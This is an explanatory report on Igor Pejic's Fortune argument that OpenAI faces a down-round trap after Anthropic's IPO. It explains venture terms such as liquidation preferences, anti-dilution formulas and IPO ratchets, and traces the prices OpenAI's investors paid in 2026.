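# OpenAI and the risk of a down round after Anthropic's IPO

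## What did Fortune argue about OpenAI?

On December 4, 2026, the business magazine Fortune published a commentary titled *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. In it, Pejic (2026) argued that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, can no longer go public at anything close to the price it has been asking of private investors. He called this a "down-round trap" and said OpenAI has been in it since November, when its rival Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. In his view, selling the most advanced AI models is now a contest between Anthropic and Google.

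The argument is Pejic's own and did not come from Fortune's reporting. He wrote *Tech Money*, a book about investing in technology, and is a banker and keynote speaker, according to *about IGOR PEJIC* on his website. Fortune's author page for him, *Igor Pejic*, labels an earlier article "Commentary". Fortune prints a notice with its commentary pieces, such as Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), that the opinions are solely those of the authors. Pejic takes his figures for the two companies from other people's reports and Anthropic's filings, and draws his own inference from them.

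### The companies and the terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to large language models. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write, and produce computer code. OpenAI created the mass market when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that customers use Anthropic's model, Claude, to write code and do other work and personal tasks. Google offers its model, Gemini, on its own and inside its office software and cloud services. Consumers who pay mostly do so by subscription. Businesses and developers also pay through an API, the interface that lets them use a model in their own software.

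Google can fund its models from its large existing business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise most of the money from investors. A private company, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, does this in funding rounds. It creates new shares and sells them to a limited group of investors, such as venture capital firms and large funds, at a negotiated price per share. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares. The pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the deal, and the post-money valuation includes the new ones. For example, if a company with 100 million shares sells 10 million more at $10 each, it raises $100 million, and its valuation is $1 billion pre-money and $1.1 billion post-money. The valuation takes the price that a few investors paid for a small part of the company and applies it to all the other shares.

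OpenAI was in the middle of such a round when Pejic wrote. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue would put in up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. The round has gone slowly since. Citing the Financial Times, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI had about $11 billion by early December in a first close, when the first investors pay while the round stays open to others.

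An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. It gives the company access to many investors who cannot take part in a private round, and lets it sell more shares later once they are trading. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, both hope to use the money to outpace each other. To go public in the United States, a company must disclose its finances in a registration document called an S-1, which OpenAI confirmed in June that it had submitted confidentially. Carvão (2026), in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street*, pointed out that listings would let markets price these companies on publicly disclosed numbers for the first time. After a listing, a company's valuation changes every trading day, while a private company's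 official price may stay the same for months.

A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price per share than in the previous sale. If the company in the example sold its next batch at $8, that would be a down round. A down round can happen even when the headline valuation rises. If the company sold 20 million new shares at $9.50, its post-money valuation would be $1.235 billion, more than before, but the investors who had paid $10 per share would still have a loss. An IPO can have the same effect as a down round, since it is also a sale of new shares at a price that earlier investors can compare with what they paid. This is the case that Pejic has in mind for OpenAI.

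### The argument, step by step

Pejic wrote an essay and did not number his points, but the reasoning comes apart fairly cleanly into six steps.

1. **Better models need ever more capital.** Building them takes enormous long-term commitments to infrastructure, and Pejic holds that in this field "cash often translates linearly to model quality". A company that cannot raise money falls behind. He describes OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO as one bad stretch in the stock market away from that fate.

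2. **Anthropic now has access to public capital and OpenAI does not.** Anthropic took in $107 billion from the IPO together with a private placement, which is a sale of shares directly to chosen investors. It can return to the public market for more.

3. **Anthropic's listing went well but not spectacularly.** It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, where many had expected $2 trillion. The shares jumped on the first day, slumped, and then recovered strongly, which Pejic calls the typical course of a technology IPO since 1980. A wild and lasting rally would have been a sign that the market could bear another, more speculative AI listing. Investors got a cautious reference price instead.

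4. **OpenAI has less revenue and far larger losses.** In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was 24 times as large. Pejic puts the growth of both companies at roughly 50% a quarter, so OpenAI cannot offer faster growth to make up for this. He sees no reason for an investor to choose OpenAI over Anthropic except a very heavy discount.

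5. **An OpenAI IPO would therefore come in well below $1.25 trillion.** It would leave the company with comparatively little cash for a contest in which spending on data centers and chips counts for so much. It would also damage the story about AI that OpenAI tells investors.

6. **Staying private does not help.** Fast growth could in time repair weak finances, but Pejic thinks the finances reflect a deeper mistake, namely that OpenAI put consumers ahead of businesses. Anthropic now receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, close to double OpenAI's share. Among consumers ChatGPT still leads, but Google is closing in. It owns the search engine and the smartphone software through which people meet AI, and it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. Anthropic is catching up among consumers as well.

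So listing now would lose OpenAI money and damage its standing, and waiting would give its rivals time to pull further ahead. Both must be true for this to be a "trap". If OpenAI could wait without losing ground, a low price today would only be an inconvenience.

### Facts, forecasts and how to test them

The best-supported parts of the argument are Anthropic's access to the stock market, its listing price, and the gap in third-quarter revenue. Even so, the revenue figures differ in quality, because Anthropic's comes from a securities filing while OpenAI, which does not publish its accounts, has only a figure reported by the Wall Street Journal. Pejic also warns that accounting differences affect the comparison of losses. A public S-1 from OpenAI would settle these numbers. The revenue gap is also new. *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Wall Street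 Journal, reports that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's only in the second quarter of 2026. A lead that opened within half a year could presumably shrink as fast, though nothing in the third-quarter figures suggests that it has begun to.

OpenAI lacks public capital partly by choice. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported in September that Altman considered a market debut "ill-advised", while Anthropic was pursuing a valuation of $2 trillion. A company can also raise money without a listing. OpenAI and Anthropic together took more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to a PitchBook count cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Private investors have funded OpenAI on a scale that few listed companies could match, and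 the current round will test whether they will continue. If OpenAI fills it at $1.25 trillion, the lack of a listing matters less than Pejic thinks.

Pejic makes a strong generalization about the industry when he links capital to model quality. Taken literally, "linearly" would mean that each extra billion dollars buys the same improvement as the last. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that a company with much less money will end up with worse models. One could test that claim by comparing what each developer spends with how its models perform. Cheap models that come close to the best are difficult to reconcile with it. Axios described how Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, unsettled the venture investors who had backed the two big American developers. Kimi K3 is one of several models that other companies can run and adapt.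 If such models stay close behind, capital buys a smaller lead than Pejic assumes. That would still be bad for OpenAI, because it would make heavy losses harder to justify.

Pejic's claim about the cautious reference price concerns how investors think, so the evidence can only be indirect. Some of it favors Pejic. Faisal, describing the Financial Times report, mentions investors' reluctance about OpenAI alongside the disappointing price of Anthropic's IPO, and one financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest in OpenAI's round. But OpenAI had already lowered its target before Anthropic listed in November, from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion by the time Dina wrote on October 25. So the IPO cannot have started the doubts about OpenAI's price, though it may well have added to them. A better test will be whether the price investors will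 pay for OpenAI rises and falls with Anthropic's shares, as it should if Pejic is right.

The heavy discount and the low IPO price are forecasts. OpenAI has not set a price and, on present plans, will not list before 2027. Pejic predicts a valuation "nowhere near" $1.25 trillion but doesn't say how large the discount would be. If OpenAI sold 5% of itself at $1.25 trillion, it would raise $62.5 billion. At $900 billion, the same 5% would bring in $45 billion, so "comparatively little cash" would still be one of the largest sums any company has raised in an IPO. The $1.25 trillion valuation is also a target for a round that OpenAI has only partly filled. Whether a later IPO would count as a down round depends on the price per share that investors have actually paid. Investors have paid the target price for the $11 billion in the first close, but it is still an asking price for the remainder.

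The claim that waiting will not help combines present facts with Pejic's prediction that the gaps will keep widening. The 55% share comes from a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and covers only API spending. Pejic concedes that this measure misses much of Google's business with companies, which Google sells as part of larger packages. Only two months before Pejic made that prediction, the signs pointed the other way. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic in October. In the same month, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, suggested that OpenAI's accelerating revenue and its consumer business, which Pejic treats as the company's basic error, might make for a better financial story than Anthropic's.

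Observers disagree about which two companies are in the race. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of November 26, also described a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, and judged them nearly level. He put OpenAI's annualized revenue (revenue over a short period, scaled up to a full year) at about $70 billion. Within days, the Wall Street Journal's sources put it at about $50 billion. Because estimates of such a basic number differ by $20 billion, confident rankings of the companies deserve some suspicion. Subscriber counts and business spending would be better evidence if someone with no stake in any of the three companies measured them the same way for each.

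### The other Fortune article of December 4

About eight hours after Pejic's commentary appeared, Fortune published Emily Forlini's news report, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). It cited the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations. This supersedes Pejic's statement that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing at about the same rate, which was based on the third quarter. It also strengthens his case, since an investor who wanted a discount for OpenAI's losses would want a larger one if growth had stopped as well.

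Forlini was nevertheless more hopeful about what Anthropic's listing meant for OpenAI. Anthropic's shares stood 45% above their IPO price that day, and she wrote that this "could bode well for OpenAI" if the company puts its affairs in order and times its own offering well. She also cited a source familiar with OpenAI's finances who said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That much money gives OpenAI some freedom to choose when to list, whereas the trap Pejic described allows little.

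Anthropic's share price is bad news for OpenAI in Pejic's article and good news in Forlini's because Pejic compares it with the mania that did not happen, while Forlini compares it with the price at which the shares first sold. By December 4, the shares had gained 45% from an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. That valued Anthropic at nearly $2.2 trillion, more than the $2 trillion it had failed to get at the outset. Pejic mentions the recovery but still treats the listing as a sobering precedent.

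Whether OpenAI's $1.25 trillion target looks reasonable depends on which Anthropic share price is used. The target was 83% of Anthropic's value at the IPO price, but about 57% at the December 4 price. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 59% of Anthropic's, so an investor who valued the two companies on revenue alone would have found the target far too high on the day of the listing and just about reasonable on December 4. But that method leaves out OpenAI's operating loss, which was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, and the fact that its revenue had stopped growing. Pejic expects the discount for these two reasons. Part of Anthropic's rise also had little to do with OpenAI. Pejic attributes it to the shares' entry into a widely followed MSCI stock index, which requires some funds to buy them, and to news of its models' progress in breaking encryption.

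## What happens when a company has to sell shares for less than before?

How much a heavy discount would hurt OpenAI depends partly on contracts. A listed company's shares are nearly all alike, so if the price falls by 40%, every holder loses 40%. A private company usually creates a new class of shares, with its own rights, for each funding round. A lower price can therefore also shift ownership from some holders to others.

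### Preferred and common shares

Founders and employees of a startup usually hold common shares, or options to buy them. Outside investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights set out in the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter. Most American startups base their charter on the National Venture Capital Association's template, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. Bartlett (2023), in *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*, examined nearly 5,000 charters from Series A rounds, typically a company's first large sale of preferred shares, and found that fewer than 3% used the template in 2004 and nearly 85% did by 2022. The template is a good guide to normal terms for a young company, but a weaker one for late rounds, where an investor putting in a very large sum can bargain for more.

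The most important of the extra rights is the liquidation preference. If the company closes or another company buys it, the preferred holders get their money back before the common holders receive anything. They can instead convert their shares into common shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds, and they will do so whenever that pays more. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes this "non-participating" form as the most common. Under the "participating" form, investors get their money back and then share in what is left.

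Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Investors hold 20 million preferred shares, for which they paid $10 each, and founders and staff hold 80 million common shares. If a buyer pays $300 million for the company, the investors use their preference to take back their $200 million, because converting to common shares would get them only $60 million. That leaves $100 million for the common shares, or $1.25 each. If the buyer pays $2 billion, the investors convert and everyone gets $20 a share. At $1 billion, or $10 a share, both choices pay the investors the same, and below that price a preferred share is worth more than a common one.

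### Anti-dilution protection

Each preferred share converts into a number of common shares equal to its original price divided by its "conversion price". Both prices are $10 at the start, so one preferred share converts into one common share. If the company later sells shares for less, anti-dilution protection lowers the conversion price, and each preferred share then converts into more than one common share.

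The NVCA template offers a weighted-average formula:

new conversion price = old price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of shares outstanding before the sale, B is the number the company would have issued for the same money at the old price, and C is the number it actually issues. Suppose the company above, with 100 million shares outstanding, sells 20 million new shares at $6. It raises $120 million, which it could have raised by selling 12 million shares at $10. The new conversion price is $10 × (100 + 12) / (100 + 20), or about $9.33, so the old investors' 20 million preferred shares now convert into about 21.4 million common shares.

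A full ratchet, an alternative in the template, cuts the conversion price all the way to the new share price, which is $6 in this example. The same preferred shares then convert into 33.3 million common shares.

| Protection for the old investors | Conversion price | Common shares they get | Stake left to founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 20.0 million | 66.7% |
| Weighted average | $9.33 | 21.4 million | 65.9% |
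| Full ratchet | $6.00 | 33.3 million | 60.0% |

The weighted average is mild because it accounts for how much the company sells. If the company sold only 2 million shares at $6, the conversion price would drop to $9.92. A full ratchet would cut it to $6 even if the company sold a single share. The result also depends on which shares count toward A. The template's "broad-based" version includes options and all the preferred shares. A narrower count makes A smaller and the adjustment larger. The conversion price in the example would be $9.20 if A included only the 80 million common shares.

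A full ratchet also makes it harder to raise new money. The new investors expected one-sixth of the company for their $120 million, but after the ratchet they would own only 15%. To get one-sixth, they would have to bargain the share price down to $5. The ratchet would then lower the earlier investors' price to $5 too, leaving the founders and staff with less than 56% of the company.

In practice, companies can often avoid part of this by negotiating. Under the template, a set proportion of the preferred holders can agree in writing to waive the adjustment, and new investors have good reason to insist that they do. The template also has a sample "pay-to-play" clause. If an existing investor doesn't put a required amount into a later round, the clause converts some or all of that investor's preferred shares into common shares, which don't carry the protection.

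### What changes at an IPO

An IPO normally ends these privileges. Under the NVCA template, all preferred shares convert into common shares just before a "Qualified IPO" and lose their liquidation preference. A Qualified IPO must raise a minimum sum and, if the parties choose, reach a minimum price per share. The template also lets the parties exempt shares sold in a Qualified IPO from the anti-dilution formula, so a low IPO price need not trigger it.

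Investors who paid the most have the most to lose from this conversion, and some negotiate protection against it, such as a veto over the IPO. The software company Evernote, for example, exempted its preferred shares from automatic conversion in any IPO below $18.04 a share (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*). People in the industry told Gornall and Strebulaev that a company may find it hard to go public unless every preferred share converts, so holders with an exemption can block a low-priced IPO or ask for something in return.

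A veto can be weaker than it looks. Charters often let a majority of all preferred holders force everyone to convert to common stock, and early investors who paid $1 a share are happy with a listing at $6. In a 2012 Delaware case cited in the template's notes, an investor in the food company Mary's Gone Crackers tried to stop such a conversion and lost. The investor's class of shares had no blocking vote of its own.

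The other kind of protection is an IPO ratchet, which guarantees investors a certain return at listing and gives them extra shares to reach it. If the investors in the example had a guarantee of 1.2 times their money, they would be owed $240 million of stock at the IPO. At an IPO price of $6, that is 40 million shares, as many as they would get at a conversion price of $5. An IPO ratchet can therefore dilute other shareholders more than a full ratchet, which only lowers the old investors' conversion price to the new share price.

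Square, a payments company, granted a guarantee of this size in October 2014, when it sold 9.7 million Series E preferred shares at $15.46 each and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. Thirteen months later it went public at $9 a share. According to Gornall and Strebulaev, the Series E holders received extra shares worth $93 million. That was about 3.5% of Square's $2.66 billion valuation before the new money from the IPO. Issuing the extra shares required no cash from Square but reduced the other shareholders' stakes.

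### Why headline valuations are too high

Square's Series E round gave it a reported valuation of $6 billion. This was the Series E price of $15.46 multiplied by 388 million shares, as if every share were worth the same. But the count included common shares and older preferred shares that lacked the Series E guarantee, as well as 19 million options that Square had not yet issued. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the whole company was worth $2.2 billion at the time.

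Their method starts from the price that the newest investors paid and assumes it was fair for the rights they received. The equation is I = E[e^(−rT) f(X)], where I is the investment, T the unknown time until an IPO, sale or closure, r the risk-free interest rate, X the company's value at that time, and f(X) what the contract pays the new investors. They model the company's value as moving at random, with a volatility of 90% a year, and calculate what each class of shares would receive in each outcome. Then they solve the equation for the company's current value.

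A typical company that raises $100 million on standard terms at a post-money valuation of $1 billion is worth $771 million, so the headline valuation overstates its value by 30%. The overstatement rises to 56% if the new investors are guaranteed at least their money back in an IPO, and to 75% if they are guaranteed a 25% return in an IPO. If they instead get a liquidation preference of twice their investment and no IPO guarantee, the overstatement is 94%.

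Gornall and Strebulaev applied the method to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In their published paper (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2020), they estimated that the valuations were overstated by 48% on average, and by more than 100% for 14 companies. The abstract of their final draft (2019) reports that 15% of the companies had given recent investors an IPO guarantee and 24% had given them a veto over low-priced IPOs. Almost half of the companies would not have been unicorns at their estimated fair value.

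A company can use such terms to hide a down round. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's fair value had fallen by 67%. They add that SpaceX may simply have had no easier way to raise money.

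The exact percentages depend on the model, but not much on the volatility it assumes. The 30% in the standard case stays between 26% and 31% for any volatility from 50% to 130%. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, which is more doubtful. If they overpaid, the company is worth even less than the model implies. The gap should be smaller for a company that is very likely to go public soon on standard terms, because its investors will probably never use their preference.

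If the typical company in the model went public at fair value the day after its funding round, its shares would sell for about 22% less than the new investors had just paid, even though nothing had gone wrong with the business. Some of the discount that Pejic predicts for OpenAI could arise the same way, so not all of it necessarily reflects the company's prospects.

### Costs outside the contract

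Even if every investor waives every protection, selling shares at a lower price leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. To raise $120 million at $10 a share, the company in the example would have to sell 12 million shares, or 10.7% of the enlarged company. At $6 a share, it would have to sell 20 million, or 16.7%. This extra dilution recurs each time the company has to raise money at the lower price.

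Employees usually lose the most, because they hold common shares or options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, and it is worth exercising only if the share price is higher. Around the time of the Series E round, Square issued many options with an exercise price of $9.11. An employee who compared that with the $15.46 the investors had paid would have expected a gain of more than $6 a share, but at the IPO price of $9 there was none. A company can replace such options with ones that have a lower exercise price, or grant more options, but this dilutes the other holders again. New recruits are better off because their exercise price is based on the lower share price.

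The damage to reputation that Pejic expects is harder to measure. Business customers who build their software around one supplier care whether it will still be investing in five years, and a researcher with several job offers will compare what each company's shares are likely to be worth. A down round gives both groups a lower public valuation to worry about. But customers and recruits read the news, and many will already have decided that the old valuation was too high, so for them the new price only confirms what they thought.

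### When a low price becomes a trap

A low share price is unpleasant for any company, but it becomes a trap only if the company needs the money, selling at that price would do it serious harm, and waiting would push the price lower.

A company doesn't need to sell shares at a lower price if it has enough cash to outlast the bad market, can borrow, or can cut spending without losing customers. Whether OpenAI would need to sell depends mainly on how quickly it is using up its cash.

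The harm is small if the old investors have weak protection or agree to waive it, and if the company can still raise what it needs. Raising enough money is easier than Pejic's argument implies, because OpenAI can sell a larger stake if its price falls. Selling 5% at a $1.25 trillion valuation would bring in $62.5 billion. At $900 billion, OpenAI would have to sell just under 7% to raise the same amount. Its existing shareholders would own a little less, but its data centers would get the same funding. The cash argument is strong only if investors won't buy the larger stake at any reasonable price.

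Waiting to sell shares lowers the price if the business is weakening or investors are losing interest in the whole industry, but it can raise the price if revenue grows fast enough. A company's valuation is its yearly revenue times the multiple of revenue that investors will pay. If revenue grows by half in a year, the multiple can fall by a third without changing the valuation. A fast-growing company can therefore often wait out a bad market, but waiting is dangerous for a company whose revenue has stalled.

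Once investors know that a company must raise money by a certain month, they can hold out for a lower price or for guarantees, which makes the sale more harmful than it would have been a year earlier. A company that expects to run short of cash does better to sell shares before it has to.

### Square, Instacart and Klarna

Other well-known companies have accepted a much lower price since Square did. Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, did so at its IPO in 2023. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, did so in a private round in 2022 and went public three years later. The figures for Instacart and Klarna, and for later trading in all three companies' shares, are rounded from press and market reports of the time.

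| Company | Highest private valuation | Down round | IPO | Later trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | $6 billion (2014) | At the IPO | $9 a share, $2.66 billion before new money (November 2015) | About $13 on the first day, above $30 at the end of 2017 |
| Instacart | $39 billion (2021) | At the IPO | $30 a share, about $10 billion (September 2023) | Below $25 at the end of 2023, above $40 at the end of 2024 |
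| Klarna | $45.6 billion (2021) | Private round at $6.7 billion (July 2022) | $40 a share, about $15 billion (September 2025) | About $46 on the first day, below $40 at the end of 2025 |

Square's price per share fell by 42% between the Series E round and the IPO, but its valuation fell by 56%. Most of the difference probably comes from how people counted the shares. The $6 billion Series E valuation counted 388 million shares, including every option, while the $2.66 billion IPO valuation counted only about 296 million, at $9 each. Comparisons of IPO and private valuations often contain this error, so the price per share is a safer measure. Square was still losing money when it listed and had a ratchet to honor, but two years later its shares were worth about twice what the Series E investors had paid.

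Instacart was already profitable when it listed and did not need the money from selling shares. In 2022, well before any investor forced it to, it had cut its internal valuation to about $24 billion so that new employees would receive shares with room to rise. The company carried on as before, but investors who had paid $125 a share in 2021 still held shares worth far less at the end of 2024.

Klarna comes closest to the situation that Pejic describes. Its losses were growing, interest rates were rising, and it raised $800 million at a valuation 85% below that of the year before. Its shareholders gave up about 12% of the company for that sum, when they would have given up less than 2% at the old valuation. But the round gave Klarna time, and by the IPO its headline valuation had more than doubled from its low, so waiting helped once it had accepted the low price. Klarna had also cut jobs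 and spending, which the leading AI developers can do less easily while their rivals are building data centers.

These cases are evidence that a company can survive even a severe public markdown, but they are weaker evidence of how often companies do. All three lasted long enough to go public, so the list leaves out startups that failed after a down round. All three also needed far less money than OpenAI does. Klarna's rescue cost less than a tenth of the $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

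### The rights attached to OpenAI's shares

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on October 28, 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The corporation's public certificate of incorporation allows for up to 17.87 billion common shares and about 5.52 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by Donovan on the blog of a company that files such certificates. OpenAI may have issued fewer shares than this.

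A memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI describes some of the rights. The nonprofit holds Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue most kinds of new shares that vote on directors, so an IPO that offered such shares to the public would probably need the nonprofit's consent. OpenAI also needs its approval for any "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in the NVCA template means a merger or sale that triggers the liquidation preference. The use of this term in OpenAI's charter suggests that the preferred shares have the usual kind of liquidation preference, but doesn't indicate its size.

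OpenAI's nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the share price. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, the nonprofit received 26% of the common equity, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI has promised any of its investors a ratchet, the nonprofit would bear part of the cost along with the employees.

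None of these three accounts gives the terms that would matter most in a down round: the size of the liquidation preference, the anti-dilution formula, and the IPO price below which preferred holders can refuse to convert. The charter normally contains these terms. The 2025 charter also predates the current round, in which some investors reduced their commitments and OpenAI lowered its target to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). The newest investors usually have the strongest reason to ask for a guarantee. It is unclear whether these investors got one, so claims that OpenAI faces a ratchet need evidence from the documents.

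If the investors who put in $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation had a guarantee as generous as Square's, and OpenAI went public at $900 billion with the same number of shares, their stock would be worth $7.9 billion at the IPO price. OpenAI would owe them $13.2 billion of stock, so it would have to give them another $5.3 billion of shares. That is about 0.6% of the company, a small loss for the other shareholders. A guarantee would become expensive only if it covered much larger investments, or if the IPO price fell far enough to trigger guarantees that earlier investors may hold at lower prices.

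## What prices have investors paid for OpenAI?

OpenAI sold new shares at two prices in 2026, $687.69 in March and $992.06 in November. An IPO priced between the two would be a down round by the usual definition, but most of the money invested that year would still have earned a profit.

Both prices come from Forge, which brokers shares in private companies and bases its figures on the charters those companies file. Forge gives the March price in *OpenAI stock* and the November price in *OpenAI Upcoming IPO*. Many other details of the rounds come from unnamed people who spoke to the press.

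### From $852 billion to $1.25 trillion

OpenAI's March round, its largest, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Most of Amazon's money came with conditions. Amazon and Nvidia also sell cloud services and chips to OpenAI, so part of their investment can return to them as revenue. They may therefore have accepted a higher price than an investor that sold nothing to OpenAI, which makes the $852 billion valuation somewhat weaker evidence of what the company was worth. In August, current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at the same valuation.

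OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley working on the offering. A few weeks later, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027. According to Forge's summary of that report, Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion, and listing sooner for less was a "nonstarter". In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. In September, Altman called an IPO "ill-advised" but gave a different reason, "everything happening with safety".

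Both reasons may be true. But if the New York Times is right, OpenAI was already avoiding a disappointing IPO price five months before Anthropic listed. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing, but that cannot be right, because Randall had reported a delay to at least 2027 by September 14. The new date is still uncertain. Kitson gives the first half of 2027, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that the company would be ready in 2027. Two weeks later, Altman said only that it planned to be public "at some point".

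With its IPO postponed, OpenAI considered another private round. Investors made the first offer in mid-September, at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI thought the valuation should be at least $1.5 trillion, citing its newest models and demand for Codex, its coding tool. Later that month, it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected, and news broke on October 22 that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion, about 4% above the investors' first offer.

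OpenAI asked for signatures by the end of the following week, but the money came in slowly. On November 2 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion (Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). By the first close on November 6, OpenAI had received about $11 billion and was hoping for $20 billion at most.

Reports differ on who paid. Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price took part in the first close, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. It lists SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz only as investors in the wider round. But two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had participated (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). In December, Kitson still described SoftBank and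 Sequoia as expected contributors, so SoftBank may have promised money it had not yet paid.

The total raised is also slightly uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a post on X that credits CNBC with reporting $15 billion on November 12. Forge still gives $11 billion in an account written after Anthropic's listing on November 19. The $15 billion may include commitments.

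### Why other investors held back

On December 1 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to fill the rest of the round. Investors complained about the price, how quickly the company uses up cash, and how little they could see of its finances (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic had lost since its founding. Some investors concluded that the two companies should not be valued in the same way. The fall in AI stocks since October also made it harder to fill the round.

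Other complaints were about trust. In September OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them the month before. Kitson adds that critics doubted the company's non-binding spending commitments, and that some backers resented being told that the lower valuation benefited them.

A discount can address complaints about OpenAI's price more easily than doubts about its revenue figures. An investor who thinks the company is worth $1 trillion will buy at that price, but one who doubts the revenue figures has no firm basis for naming any price and may prefer to wait until a public S-1 settles them. This is one reason to think OpenAI's difficulties in the private market don't directly determine its IPO price, although the audited numbers could turn out worse than investors expect.

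In reply, OpenAI pointed to its growth and forecast that revenue would rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. At $1.25 trillion, investors are paying about 36 times the 2026 figure and 12 times the 2027 figure, so most of the case for the price depends on revenue tripling in a year. OpenAI has also been working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and small investors, but the wealthy individuals have so far shown little interest.

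### What each valuation counts

These reports mix pre-money and post-money valuations. The March figure of $852 billion is post-money, so it includes the $122 billion that OpenAI raised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) had given a pre-money figure of $730 billion.

It is less certain whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. Dina, citing CNBC, reported in October that it does not, while Forge labels it post-money, meaning that it does. CNBC's account seems a little more likely to be right, because it came from people familiar with the deal and addressed the question directly, whereas Forge puts every round under the same post-money heading. The difference hardly matters here, because the first close added less than 1% to the company's value, and even $20 billion would add only 1.6%.

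| Date | Event | Valuation | Basis | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sale of $1 billion in new shares | $500 billion | Post-money | $47.14 |
| March 31, 2026 | Sale of $122 billion in new shares | $852 billion | Post-money ($730 billion pre-money) | $687.69 |
| August 2026 | Employees sell about $7 billion in existing shares | $852 billion | No new money | About $688, if the share count was unchanged |
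| September 2026 | Investors' offer | $1.2 trillion | Not stated | None reported |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's asking price | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion | Probably pre-money | None reported |
| November 6, 2026 | First close, about $11 billion in new shares | $1.25 trillion | Pre-money (CNBC) or post-money (Forge) | $992.06 |

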